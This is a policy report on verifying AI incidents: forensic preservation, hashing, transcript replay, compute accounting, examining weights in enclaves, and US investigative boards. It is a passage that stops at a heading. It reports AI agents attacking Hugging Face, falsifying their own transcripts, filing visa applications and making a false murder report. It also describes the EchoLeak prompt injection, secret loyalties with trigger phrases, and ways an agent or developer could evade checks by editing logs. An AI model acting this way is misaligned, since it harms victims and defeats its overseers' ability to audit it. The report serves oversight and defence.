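In the US, a company must generally keep relevant evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime. Neither rule helps if an automatic process deletes the logs on day 3 and the developer discovers the incident on day 4. A legislature could fix this by letting a verifier order the developer and the victim to stop deleting records from named systems as soon as somebody makes a claim. They would not have to hand anything over yet, so disputes about secrecy, searches and privilege could be heard later.

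## How to examine weights, logs and compute records without leaking them

Once a developer stops deleting its records, a verifier has to copy them, show that nobody altered the copies, and find out whether anything is missing. It may also need to examine the model's weights, which are the developer's most valuable secret and could do a lot of harm if somebody stole them. Tools exist for much of this work, but many help only if the developer installed them before the incident.

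### Two schemes for investigating an AI incident

Digital forensics is the recovery of evidence from computers in a form that a court can trust. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, adapt it to incidents in which an AI system may be the cause. They divide the work into four phases:

1. **Collection:** finding the evidence and acquiring it.
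2. **Preservation:** keeping it in a state that investigators can show is unchanged, with a record of who handled it.
3. **Analysis:** working out what happened and why, including the possibility that nobody attacked the system and it did harm while working as designed.
4. **Reporting:** presenting the findings, with a level of confidence for each.

How much investigators can do in each phase depends on their access. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use the usual labels for levels of access but define them by the evidence an investigator holds. Grey-box investigators have logs, instructions and transcripts, and white-box investigators also have the weights and training data. By these definitions, METR and Redwood did a grey-box investigation of the Hugging Face attack, since they could read the internal model's transcripts but not examine the model.

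In the paper's running example, a financial firm's AI assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The developer searches its training data and finds poisoned examples that explain the behaviour, which supports a high-confidence conclusion. The firm has only its own logs, but it can show that a suspicious document in the assistant's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. An outside regulator sees harmful answers from a model that the developer has since updated, so the regulator cannot tell whether the model was faulty or the input was malicious. The developer can give the most confident account but also has the most to lose, which is a good reason to give a verifier the same access.

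In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) concentrate on which records to keep. They look for causes in the system itself (such as its training), in its context (such as a web page it read), and in errors of observation, understanding, decision or action. To tell these causes apart, investigators need activity logs, documentation of the system and information about the agent's tools.

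One example is EchoLeak, a flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public advisories showed that the safeguards had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instructions for the user's or had recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. The agent's input matters even more to a verifier than how the agent interpreted it, because the input can show whether the person running the agent asked for an attack or a stranger's email hijacked the agent.

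Neither scheme has much of a track record. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call theirs a first scaffold and say that nobody has evaluated it across real investigations.

### Which evidence disappears first

Forensic investigators normally save the most short-lived evidence first, following what they call an order of volatility. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose one for AI systems:

1. Memory on the AI chips, which the next request may overwrite.
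2. The context window, meaning everything the model had in front of it, including its instructions. It usually vanishes with the request unless a server logs it.
3. Network traffic and tool commands in transit, which only a recorder already running can catch.
4. Ordinary memory on the machines that run the agent.
5. Server logs of requests and responses.
6. The collection of documents the model can search, which changes as people edit it.
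7. Saved transcripts and the agent's own stored notes.
8. Model weights.
9. Training data and the records of how the developer used it.

The first three will nearly always be gone before anyone makes a claim. The context window would be the most serious loss, because it can show who was directing the system. The weights will probably still exist next month, so a verifier should secure the server logs before they expire and leave any argument about weights until afterwards.

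The order is only a rule of thumb. Logs that a company deletes every 24 hours may disappear before the memory of a machine that nobody restarts, so the verifier should ask each company for its deletion schedule straight away.

### From copying the logs to rerunning the model

The verifier first has the developer, the victim and any intermediary cloud provider suspend data deletion. It then copies their logs to storage that nobody can overwrite. Staff should isolate affected machines from the network but leave them on until their memory has been copied. Staff also need to keep the exact model version involved, even if the developer has withdrawn it.

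The next step is to compute a cryptographic hash of every file and give the list of hashes to more than one party. The hashes will reveal later changes but not who made them, so the chain of custody records who handled each item. *Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also distinguishes between detecting an alteration and attributing it.

A hash also cannot show what happened to a file before the hash was computed. If an agent had already falsified its transcript, as some did in July, the hash would show only that the false version had not changed since. A developer can reduce this risk by hashing each record as the system writes it and including the previous record's hash, so that a later deletion breaks the chain. Somebody outside the company must hold the latest hash, or the company could rebuild the whole chain. *A Black Box for Agentic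 Processes* (2026) proposes a blockchain for this, though a court or an auditor could probably hold the hash just as well.

The verifier must then confirm that it has the right model. A product name is not enough because developers can change a model without telling anyone. Under a scheme in *IMMACULATE* (2026), a provider publishes a hash of its model at deployment, which commits it to one version without revealing the weights. The verifier can later hash the preserved weights and compare the two hashes. A match shows that the preserved weights are the version the provider committed to, but not that this version was running during the incident.

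Replaying a transcript can help a verifier check whether the claimed model produced it. A language model picks each token partly at random, using a number called a seed. In principle, the same model, input and seed should produce the same text, but tiny numerical differences can change the output. *DiFR* (2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical runs of the model Qwen-3-235B, with random choice switched off, produced 80 different outputs. *DiFR* therefore measures how closely the recorded tokens match what the model would have chosen. With 300 tokens, this method can almost perfectly distinguish a model from a copy compressed to 4-bit numbers, and a typical agent transcript is thousands of times longer.

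Some replay methods compare only the model's internal values. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) warns that a dishonest provider could write any text, compute matching values afterwards and pass the check. Seeds make this much harder because they leave the provider almost no freedom over which tokens to claim. But no replay can check tool results, since the model did not write them. If a transcript contains a false reply from a substation's computer, a verifier can detect it only from the electricity company's logs.

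To look for the cause, the verifier reruns the model with the same instructions, settings and tools as in the incident, but on a sealed network with replicas of the real targets. It repeats the run many times, then changes one thing, such as removing a suspicious email, to see whether the behaviour stops. If the behaviour doesn't recur in the reruns, that is weak evidence that the model was not at fault. For example, one of OpenAI's July agents would probably not have attacked Hugging Face if it had been rerun alone with a solvable task and no message board.

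Finally, the verifier compares the transcripts with network and compute records that the model could not alter. Accurate timestamps make this far easier. The transcripts OpenAI supplied had approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, so Wijk and colleagues had to reconstruct those. They checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

### Finding runs that the transcripts leave out

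Suppose the electricity company traces the commands that switched off its substations to a group of eight machines that Model X's developer uses for testing. The developer hands over 40 transcripts from that night, and none mentions a substation. (All the numbers are invented.)

The transcripts contain 48 million tokens. The verifier reruns a few on the same kind of machine, with the same number of agents at once, and finds that one machine gets through a million tokens an hour. It can then compare the work in the transcripts with the time the machines were busy:

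| | Machine-hours |
|---|---|
| Busy time in the usage records | 62 |
| Time needed for the 40 transcripts | 48 |
| Loading the model and restarting | 2 |
| Unexplained | 12 |

An average transcript took 1.2 machine-hours, so there is room for about ten missing runs.

This result depends heavily on the measured speed. If the machines processed only 800,000 tokens an hour that night, the 40 transcripts would account for 60 machine-hours and nothing would be missing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), which describes this kind of compute accounting, gives an example of chips doing 50 percent more work than their operator declared because they repeated calculations to save memory.

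The verifier therefore needs to identify each missing run. The scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to machines, lists 50 jobs, ten of which have no transcript. Machine 7 was running one of those ten at 2:10 a.m., when network records show the machine connecting to the electricity company. The verifier can then demand that job's transcript. If the developer says it was lost in a crash, the server's error logs should show the crash.

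An agent with administrator rights might have edited the scheduler's list, so the busy time should come from a separate source, such as the data centre's electricity meter or, if the developer rents the machines, the cloud provider's bills.

Comparing compute totals can reveal a missing batch but not a missing run in a very large test. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July experiments, so the compute used by one of them would be smaller than the measurement error. A copy of Model X running on somebody else's machines would leave no gap in the developer's records. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspections and satellite images for finding undeclared data centres, but neither would help much in finding a copy that a criminal runs on a few rented machines.

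### Four ways to examine the weights

In the first week, a verifier can often do without studying the weights closely. It needs them mainly to look for a secret loyalty, or to judge whether a model is likely to misbehave again. There are four main ways to get access (the setup times are rough estimates):

| | What the verifier can learn | Setup | What could leak | Whom it must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
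| On the developer's premises | Potentially everything, including training records and what staff know | Hours for a team already inside, otherwise a week or so to agree terms | Whatever visitors remember or copy; the verifier's tests | The developer, to show the real model and records |
| Special interface | Answers, token probabilities and some internal states | Hours if it exists, otherwise weeks | Details of the model's design; the verifier's tests | The developer, to connect the right model |
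| Secure enclave | Results of tests that both sides approved | Weeks of legal work and code review the first time | Very little, unless the hardware or software is flawed | The chip maker, the cloud provider and whoever wrote the software inside |
| Copy sent to the verifier | Anything the weights can reveal, in private | Probably months to build a secure site | The whole model | The developer, to send the right copy, and its own security staff |

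In March 2025, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* described working on the developer's premises as the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". Sixteen months later, METR and Redwood were working inside OpenAI, so the obstacle was evidently not technical.

An interface keeps the weights on the developer's servers but still reveals something about them. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that token probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture. Deeper access might let an evaluator recover some of the weights. The developer can also see the verifier's tests, a weakness that *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) finds in many proposals for outside access. A developer that had trained a secret loyalty into the model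 would learn which trigger phrases the verifier had tried.

An enclave is meant to let a verifier test a developer's weights while keeping both the weights and the tests secret. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts everything it holds in memory, so the computer's owner cannot read it. As the enclave starts, it hashes each layer of software it loads and signs the list of hashes with a key built into the chip. Each side checks the list before sending anything. The tests then run on the weights inside the enclave, and only the result both sides agreed to release comes out.

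In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) tried this on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small proprietary Google model, using safety prompts that no model had ever processed. The independent AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) evaluated the outputs. The test ran in an enclave on a single Nvidia H100 chip, a setup that reduces speed by less than 5 percent.

The result is promising, but a verifier that did not trust the developer could not rely on this version. AVERI had to accept some Google code that it could not inspect, and outsiders could not rebuild parts of the system software to check their hashes. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. In the trial, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and verified the enclave's signed report. A verifier would want the enclave on its own machines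 or on another company's cloud.

The developer and the verifier must both approve all the code, and whoever starts the enclave can switch it off. The developer could therefore block the verifier's tests unless the verifier had a legal right to run them. A signed list of software also does not show that the weights are the ones involved in the incident. To check that, the enclave would have to hash the weights and compare the result with a hash the developer had deposited earlier.

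Model size is another problem. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each takes up 2,000 gigabytes, and an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so storing the weights alone would take 25 chips. Trask and colleagues describe clusters of linked enclaves as their next milestone.

In small trials, legal agreements and code review cause more delay than computing. Trask and colleagues found that this work took more effort than anything technical in a 2024 test by the UK AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. The evaluation took less than two hours once everything was in the enclave, according to *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025). It used GPT-2, a tiny model from 2019, and five rows of data.

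### Trade secrets and theft

Developers have serious reasons to restrict access. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that intruders or insiders can get round some conventional protections, and every investigator with access to the weights is another insider. The risk is worst just after an incident. If a model has attacked a power grid and its weights then leak, anyone with enough chips can run it, and a shutdown order won't stop the copies. A government might also invent an incident to obtain a rival's model. Investigators who work with several companies could unintentionally pass one company's methods to another.

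Investigators in other industries already handle secrets of this kind. Air accident investigators examine confidential aircraft designs with help from the manufacturer's own engineers. Nuclear inspectors work under "managed access", which lets a country cover sensitive equipment as long as the inspectors can still answer their question. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency began developing instruments that would measure a nuclear warhead and show only a green or red light. They never put the instruments into routine use, but an enclave uses a similar idea.

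Charnock and colleagues think evaluators are unlikely to leak information, and that ordinary precautions would deal with most of the risk. These precautions include escorts, document rooms, accounts that expire automatically and a record of every file an evaluator opens. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes "clean teams", people who see confidential information but have no part in their organization's competitive decisions.

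Nuclear inspection is a better comparison than aviation, because a thief with a model's weights needs only suitable chips to run it, while someone who steals an aircraft design still needs a factory. The nuclear comparison supports inspecting weights on the developer's premises rather than handing out copies. It doesn't justify withholding logs, which can be sensitive but cannot be used to run the model.

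Investigators will rarely finish searching the weights before a seven-day emergency order expires. The EU's code for developers treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, though outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week. A verifier should therefore report its findings from the logs first and say plainly that it has not yet ruled out a secret loyalty in the model.

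### What works on the largest models

Investigators can copy and hash logs, and match transcripts to a victim's records, at any scale. They can examine the largest models on the developer's premises, and interfaces that return token probabilities are not technically difficult to build. Some cloud services already link an answer to a model version. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft runs one such service inside an enclave and lets anyone check which versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions Microsoft has approved.

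Replay with seeds looks practical, but it only works if the developer saved them. Enclaves large enough for a frontier model are still a research project. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to prove mathematically that a particular model produced a particular answer, which is also still a research project. The proof could be checked on an ordinary computer and would not even reveal how many layers the model has.

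Monitoring chips from outside is also at an early stage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs with a 1 percent false-alarm rate, but the power data was simulated. Their method relies on the regular rhythm of training, so it would not distinguish a rogue agent from ordinary ones. Such monitors can also fail without warning. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026), one began to miss hidden training after the experimenters let some training into its examples of normal work.

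### What to install before an incident

For a check to take hours, a developer would need to have these in place:

- a hash of every model version, including internal ones, deposited outside the company before the version first runs;
- a record of each agent's actions, with exact times, on storage that no agent can reach;
- the seeds, settings and tool results needed for a replay;
- compute usage records, copied daily to someone outside the team that runs the jobs;
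- a tested command that suspends all automatic deletion;
- a secure room, investigators who have already passed security checks, and enough reserved chips to run the largest model.

Storage would cost money but looks manageable. *IMMACULATE* estimates that checking a model's output requires about one kilobyte of data per token, even for the largest open models. A company that processed a trillion tokens a day would produce a petabyte of this data daily, or 30 petabytes a month. OpenAI was already searching about 50 petabytes for its review of agent incidents.

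Ezell and colleagues suggest a default period for keeping records, which the developer would extend for riskier uses or if an investigation began. They point to Anthropic, which normally stores inputs and outputs for 30 days. Thirty days may be reasonable for customers' conversations, but it is too short for a developer's own tests. Under that limit, OpenAI would have deleted its transcript of the Medicare break-in more than three weeks before its security team recorded the breach. Some business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing, so an incident involving one of them might leave no transcript. Ezell and colleagues would limit who can get such an agreement.

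With these preparations, the case of the 40 transcripts might take a day. Suspending deletion and hashing the files would take the first hour or two, and comparing the model's hash with the deposited one would take minutes. Replaying a few transcripts and adding up the machine-hours might take the afternoon. By evening the verifier could report that Model X's developer had left out about ten runs, one of which had connected to the electricity company. It would still need the missing transcript to determine whether anyone had told the agent to do it.

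## US boards for investigating cyber and AI incidents

The verifier would need legal authority over the developer to get that missing transcript, and enough protection from the government to publish what it found. The Cyber Safety Review Board had a similar job in the United States. It examined major hacks from 2022 until January 2025, when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) dismissed its members during an inquiry. In autumn 2026, members of Congress proposed two replacements for the board. A White House task force has told AI companies to report incidents to the government, although the White House might itself be the one claiming an AI emergency.

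### The Cyber Safety Review Board

President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, after Russian hackers broke into federal agencies through software from SolarWinds. Its job was to review significant cyber incidents, including how agencies responded to them. Herr (2024), an Atlantic Council researcher who testified to the Senate about the board, lists government seats for bodies including the Defense and Justice Departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The other members came mostly from private companies and kept their jobs while serving. The board could not compel anyone to give it evidence.

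The Cyber Safety Review Board still produced one very tough report, on a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of more than 500 people, including the US Commerce Secretary. The board concluded in April 2024 that the intrusion had been preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft had published a likely explanation of how the hackers got the key, then admitted to the board in November 2023 that it was inaccurate. The company corrected the public version only four months later, after repeated questions from the board.

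Microsoft had good reasons to cooperate because it sells a lot of software to the government, but other companies might be less helpful. The Record's *DHS pushes Congress to formally establish Cyber Safety Review Board* reports that Rob Silvers, the DHS official who chaired the board, wanted Congress to give the board subpoena power, though he expected to use it rarely. DHS's proposal, *A Bill to Establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023), would have kept the board inside DHS and let the Secretary appoint its outside members, but Congress never passed it.

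Witnesses disagreed about subpoenas at a January 2024 hearing (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *The Cyber Safety Review Board*, 2024). Herr supported them because companies may have profits to protect, according to The Washington Times (2024). The usual objection is that companies would stop volunteering information and let their lawyers answer instead. That is a real drawback, but a verifier with a week to report cannot risk depending on a company's goodwill, as METR and Redwood had to at OpenAI.

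Members' outside jobs drew complaints about conflicts of interest. The board's deputy chair, Heather Adkins, stepped aside from the Microsoft review because she worked for Google, a competitor. The Washington Times points out that these conflicts are hard to eliminate because security experts move between government and industry, and the top security companies have government clients. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) recommends a mix of full-time and part-time members and a public process for handling conflicts.

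The government seats also created a conflict of interest, because officials could end up reviewing their own agencies. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds hack, which had embarrassed several of the agencies represented on it. The board instead began with a flaw in the widely used Log4j software and never reviewed SolarWinds. Officials said that others had already studied that hack thoroughly. That may well be true, but if the government chooses a board's cases, embarrassing ones can go unreviewed even when every report is honest.

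On 20 January 2025, the first day of the Trump administration, the acting Secretary of Homeland Security ended all memberships of the department's advisory committees. This stopped the Cyber Safety Review Board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese hackers who had broken into American telephone companies. Because the order covered every committee, it is weak evidence that anyone wanted to stop the investigation. Four Democratic senators asked the new Secretary to bring the board back, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*, but this does not appear to have happened.

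### The National Transportation Safety Board

People who want a stronger board usually point to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), as Arnold and Llerena did. NTSB staff can enter an accident site, inspect and copy records, and issue subpoenas that courts will enforce. The agency determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it does not regulate or punish anyone. People suing for damages cannot use its reports as evidence.

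The NTSB began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. Congress made it fully independent in 1974, declaring in the law that no agency could do this work properly unless it was "totally separate and independent". One reason was that the NTSB might have to criticize the department. In February 2024, DFRLab suggested that the Cyber Safety Review Board could eventually become independent too, but should stay at DHS in the near term because it had benefited from being there. That advice was reasonable at the time, but less than a year later DHS removed all of the board's members.

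The NTSB has only about 400 employees, so it borrows expertise through what it calls the party system:

1. The investigator in charge invites organizations whose staff or products were involved, such as the manufacturer, the airline and the pilots' union. The aviation regulator always takes part.
2. Each party sends technical experts, but no lawyers or insurers.
3. The experts join groups led by NTSB staff, who collect facts about matters such as the engines or the crew.
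4. The parties can propose conclusions in writing, but NTSB staff do the analysis alone and the board votes on the cause.

Critics object that a manufacturer facing lawsuits sees the evidence early and can influence how investigators interpret it, while victims' families cannot be parties to the investigation. In a study that the NTSB commissioned in the late 1990s, RAND warned of these conflicts of interest and recommended that the board use more outside experts. After a Boeing 737 crashed near Pittsburgh in 1994, Boeing argued that the pilot had pressed the wrong rudder pedal. The NTSB took more than four years to conclude that the rudder had probably moved in the opposite direction to the pilot's command.

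Defenders reply that nobody knows an aircraft as well as the people who built it, and that a manufacturer whose engineers find a fault can start fixing it straight away. The parties also have opposing interests, so if Boeing blames the pilot, the pilots' union has good reason to look for a fault in the rudder. The NTSB can also discipline a party. In 2018 it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash involving the company's driver-assistance system, after Tesla published its own account of the crash. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to investigative information for a similar breach.

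A party system would suit many AI incidents. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI admitted the investigators on its own terms and chose what they could ask. Under NTSB rules, the investigators would instead have admitted OpenAI as a party to their investigation. Hugging Face would also have been a party, and it had its own logs and a strong interest in a complete answer. But in some cases the developer would be the only party with any evidence. For example, no victim could have contradicted OpenAI's account of what its agents were doing on the message board in early July, before the attack began.

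Legal powers also would not recover records that were never created or no longer exist. An AI company that had kept no transcript could not produce one under subpoena. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing 737 MAX 9 in flight. Two months later, the NTSB's chair told the Senate that Boeing had still not supplied records of the factory work on that panel. Boeing said it had probably never created them, and its security cameras had recorded over their footage after 30 days.

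Two other features would not work well for AI incidents. The NTSB normally publishes preliminary facts after about 30 days and takes one to two years to finish, which is too slow for a vote in the first week. It must also give up its priority in an investigation to the FBI if the Attorney General, after consulting the NTSB's chair, determines that somebody may have caused the accident deliberately. That rule makes sense for a bombing, but if Congress copied it for AI, a government could take control of an inquiry by describing the incident as a foreign attack, even though that might be the claim in dispute.

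### Two bills for a new board

Senator Ed Markey, a Democrat, introduced the Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations Act in September 2026. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a five-member board with the same terms and party limits as the NTSB. The board could subpoena witnesses and would employ engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts. According to ExecutiveGov, it would have to publish its findings and run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses.

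The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced on 18 November by Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, with Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA, part of DHS. According to ExecutiveGov, the board would use published criteria to select "significant cyber incidents" for review, including attacks linked to AI. Each investigation would need a majority vote of the board. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the bill also includes rules on membership, conflicts of interest and access to information.

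Neither board could enforce rules or assign legal liability. Published accounts of the bills leave several important points unclear, including whether the board in CISA could issue subpoenas.

| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board | Markey's board | ROOT CAUSE board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | President, with Senate approval; five-year terms; at most three of five from one party | Agencies had seats; DHS appointed outside members | As for the NTSB | Set by the bill; appointing official not reported |
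| Removal | By law, only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance | DHS could dismiss outside members at will | Not reported | Not reported |
| Budget | Congress votes it each year | No separate funding in law | Not reported | Not reported |
| Conflicts of interest | Full-time members; parties take no part in the analysis | Part-time members; they stepped aside case by case | Not reported | Set by the bill |
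| Access | Subpoena, entry and inspection | Voluntary | Subpoena | Set by the bill; no subpoena power reported |
| Publication | Public reports | Public reports | Public reports required | Recommendations; Congress oversees the board |
| Speed | About 30 days for first facts, one to two years for a final report | Nearly eight months in the Microsoft case | No deadline reported | No deadline reported; needs a vote to start |

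Markey's board comes closer to a verifier. If it had existed in July, it could have demanded OpenAI's transcripts and chosen its own questions. However, the bill concentrates on critical infrastructure, and someone might have argued that Hugging Face didn't qualify. The board would also coordinate with the Secretary of Commerce. This might only mean avoiding duplicate requests, but the Secretary signed the order against Fable 5 and would issue the emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act.

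The vote in the ROOT CAUSE Act makes sense because a small staff cannot investigate every hack, but it could also let a reluctant majority block an inquiry without giving reasons. A better rule for emergencies would automatically open a case whenever a claim is used to justify restricting a model, and the board would vote only on whether to close it.

Refusing to assign blame should help investigators, because employees will say more if their answers cannot be used to sue the company. A verifier still has to say who was directing the system, which will often amount to blaming someone. It could report that one customer's account sent the instructions and leave the courts to decide whether the customer broke the law.

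Both bills also focus on cyber incidents, but some AI incidents are not hacks. RMF24's *Incydent z AI. Model wysyłał fałszywe wnioski wizowe i zgłosił fikcyjne zabójstwo* reports that a Claude model sent Philadelphia police a false report of a murder. No computer system was compromised, so it is unclear whether either board would have taken the case. It is also unclear whether either would have investigated a capability claim such as the one about Fable 5.

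Both bills, like the shutdown bills, will lapse in January. The House's new Democratic majority may not wait for a board. *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Democrats plan to investigate AI companies themselves.

### Reporting incidents to the White House

For now, the Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on 4 October, is in charge of the main federal effort to collect incident reports. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads the group with the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, a Pentagon under secretary and the head of the government's personnel office. Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026) quotes Trump's announcement that the group reports to him and his chief of staff.

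Its first action followed Anthropic's admission that a model had filed visa applications, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility, and called reporting a national security duty. UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that no account of the demand explained how the government would check compliance or punish a company that did not report. The legal basis is also unclear. Channel NewsAsia's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* found in September that no federal law generally required AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that had not yet caused concrete harm.

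Emil Michael, the Pentagon official, is designing the reporting system, which is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The group adopted its charter on 15 October, so its 120 days end on 12 February 2027. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that Clayton said mandatory reporting is under consideration. But Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* describes a charter limited to improving the government's response under existing powers, with the industry taking the lead in managing risks.

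By November the emphasis had moved from threats to incentives. Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* says that at a meeting on the 12th, Michael reported progress on national standards for AI developers' reports, and the group discussed how banks, energy companies and similar businesses could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, citing Bloomberg, says officials urged agencies to limit companies' liability for cyber incidents for 12 months. Limiting liability may produce more reports, but it would work better if the protection applied only to companies that reported promptly and kept their logs. Otherwise a company could report late and still be protected.

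The voluntary federal guidance of 16 October, which defines "super intelligence control incidents", also lists ten practices for handling them. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, they ask developers to:

- preserve model weights, logs and even the actions that a system blocked;
- have people verify key facts, and check the analysis with models from outside the family that caused the incident;
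- share timelines and transcripts with the affected organizations' responders;
- replay the incident to confirm that the new safeguards would have caught it before restarting.

Under these practices, a model from another family would have checked GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the Hugging Face attack, and Services Australia would have received a transcript. But developers are asked to send their voluntary reports to the NSA and to an AI centre in the Commerce Department. Both are part of the executive branch, so a false claim by the White House could go unchallenged even if the developer reported the truth. A simple improvement would be to send a copy of every report to Congress or an independent board at the same time.

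The six companies that signed the White House Accord in September also agreed to hire independent auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* reports that they have promised to do so by the end of the year and that an independent committee is due to meet by 31 January 2027. The companies will choose and presumably pay these auditors, as Anthropic would with Accenture.

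### Checking a claim made by a superior

The Super Intelligence Force would be badly placed to check a claim like the one made about Fable 5. Its members include Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who received Amazon's warning, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who celebrated the order. David Sacks, who publicly defended the order, is an outside participant. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed it, attended the November meeting. They might judge the evidence honestly, but they would be reviewing their own decision, and the President could dismiss nearly all of them for an inconvenient answer.

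A separate board would be safer, though the President could still influence it in several ways.

**Appointment.** If one member of a five-person board leaves each year, a president appoints four of the five within a single term. The party limit helps less than it seems, because a president can choose sympathetic members of the other party or leave their seats empty. A board inside CISA would also depend on that agency's director. Nextgov reports that in November Trump nominated for that post the security chief of Palantir, which sells AI software to the government.

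A bill that copied the NTSB's protection against dismissal might not protect anyone during an emergency. The law allows NTSB members to be removed only for poor performance or misconduct, but Trump removed one, Alvin Brown, in May 2025. That same month, the Supreme Court let him keep members of two other protected boards out of office while they sued. In January he had also dismissed three members of the board that reviews government surveillance, which left it without a quorum.

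In its 2026 budget request, the administration proposed closing the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and was modelled on the NTSB. Congress decides what to fund, but a board that may lose its staff next year will struggle to hire experts whom AI companies also want. Funding a board for several years at a time would help.

A government can also revoke a verifier's security clearance, which could leave them in the job but unable to read classified evidence. In April 2025 Trump revoked the clearance of Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA who had served on the Cyber Safety Review Board until the dismissals. Krebs had contradicted Trump's claims about fraud in the 2020 election.

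### Secret intelligence and speed

There is a serious case for letting the executive check the claim anyway. If a foreign government directed an attack, the best evidence may be an intercepted message or a report from a spy. Clayton's agencies have staff on duty all night and could compare that evidence with a developer's logs within hours. An outside board would need members with security clearances and a secure place to work. If its report accidentally revealed how the NSA had intercepted a message, the NSA might lose that source during the attack.

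Intelligence agencies sometimes contradict a president. In March 2025, Trump invoked a 1798 wartime law to deport Venezuelans, claiming that their government was directing a gang's invasion of the United States. An intelligence assessment in April concluded that the Venezuelan government was probably not directing the gang. In May, Clayton's predecessor dismissed the acting head of the council that wrote the assessment. Her office said it was removing political bias from intelligence work. Whatever the reason, the next analyst asked to check an emergency claim will remember the dismissal. The assessment became public only through a freedom of information request.

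Secrecy also affects only part of the claim. In the invented blackout, the electricity company's login records would not be classified, and secret intelligence would mainly help to identify who was directing the attacker. Outsiders would find it hardest to check whether the attacker was directed from abroad, which is also what the government would have the strongest reason to claim, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires a foreign threat.

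One solution is to give a few board members clearances before any emergency and let them read the intelligence in a secure room. They could publish one sentence saying whether the intelligence supported the claim, without describing it. If the government refused to show them the evidence, they could report that the logs confirmed an attack but that they had seen nothing to confirm who ordered it. The government could still use its own faster assessment to justify an order during the first few days.

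Congress could also appoint the board itself, so that the president could neither appoint nor dismiss its members. In a 1976 case about the Federal Election Commission, the Supreme Court accepted that Congress can appoint officials whose powers are only to investigate and inform. But if an emergency order lapsed unless the board confirmed the claim, the board's power would go beyond investigating and informing, and the Court would probably require the president or another executive official to appoint its members. A board appointed by Congress could still publish its findings before a vote. However, its members might want to embarrass a president from the other party as much as the president's own officials would want to agree with him.

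## The AI safety institutes as incident verifiers

A new investigation board would need staff who can read agents' transcripts and developers willing to give them access. Several governments' AI safety institutes, which test advanced models, already have some such staff and access. The institutes have worked together in an international network since 2024, so the network is an obvious candidate for a verifier. But nearly all its members depend on developers' goodwill for access, and they belong to governments whose claims they might have to check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also lost control of agents in one of its own tests in July 2026, and it had not arranged beforehand for an outside investigator.

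### The network and its changing names

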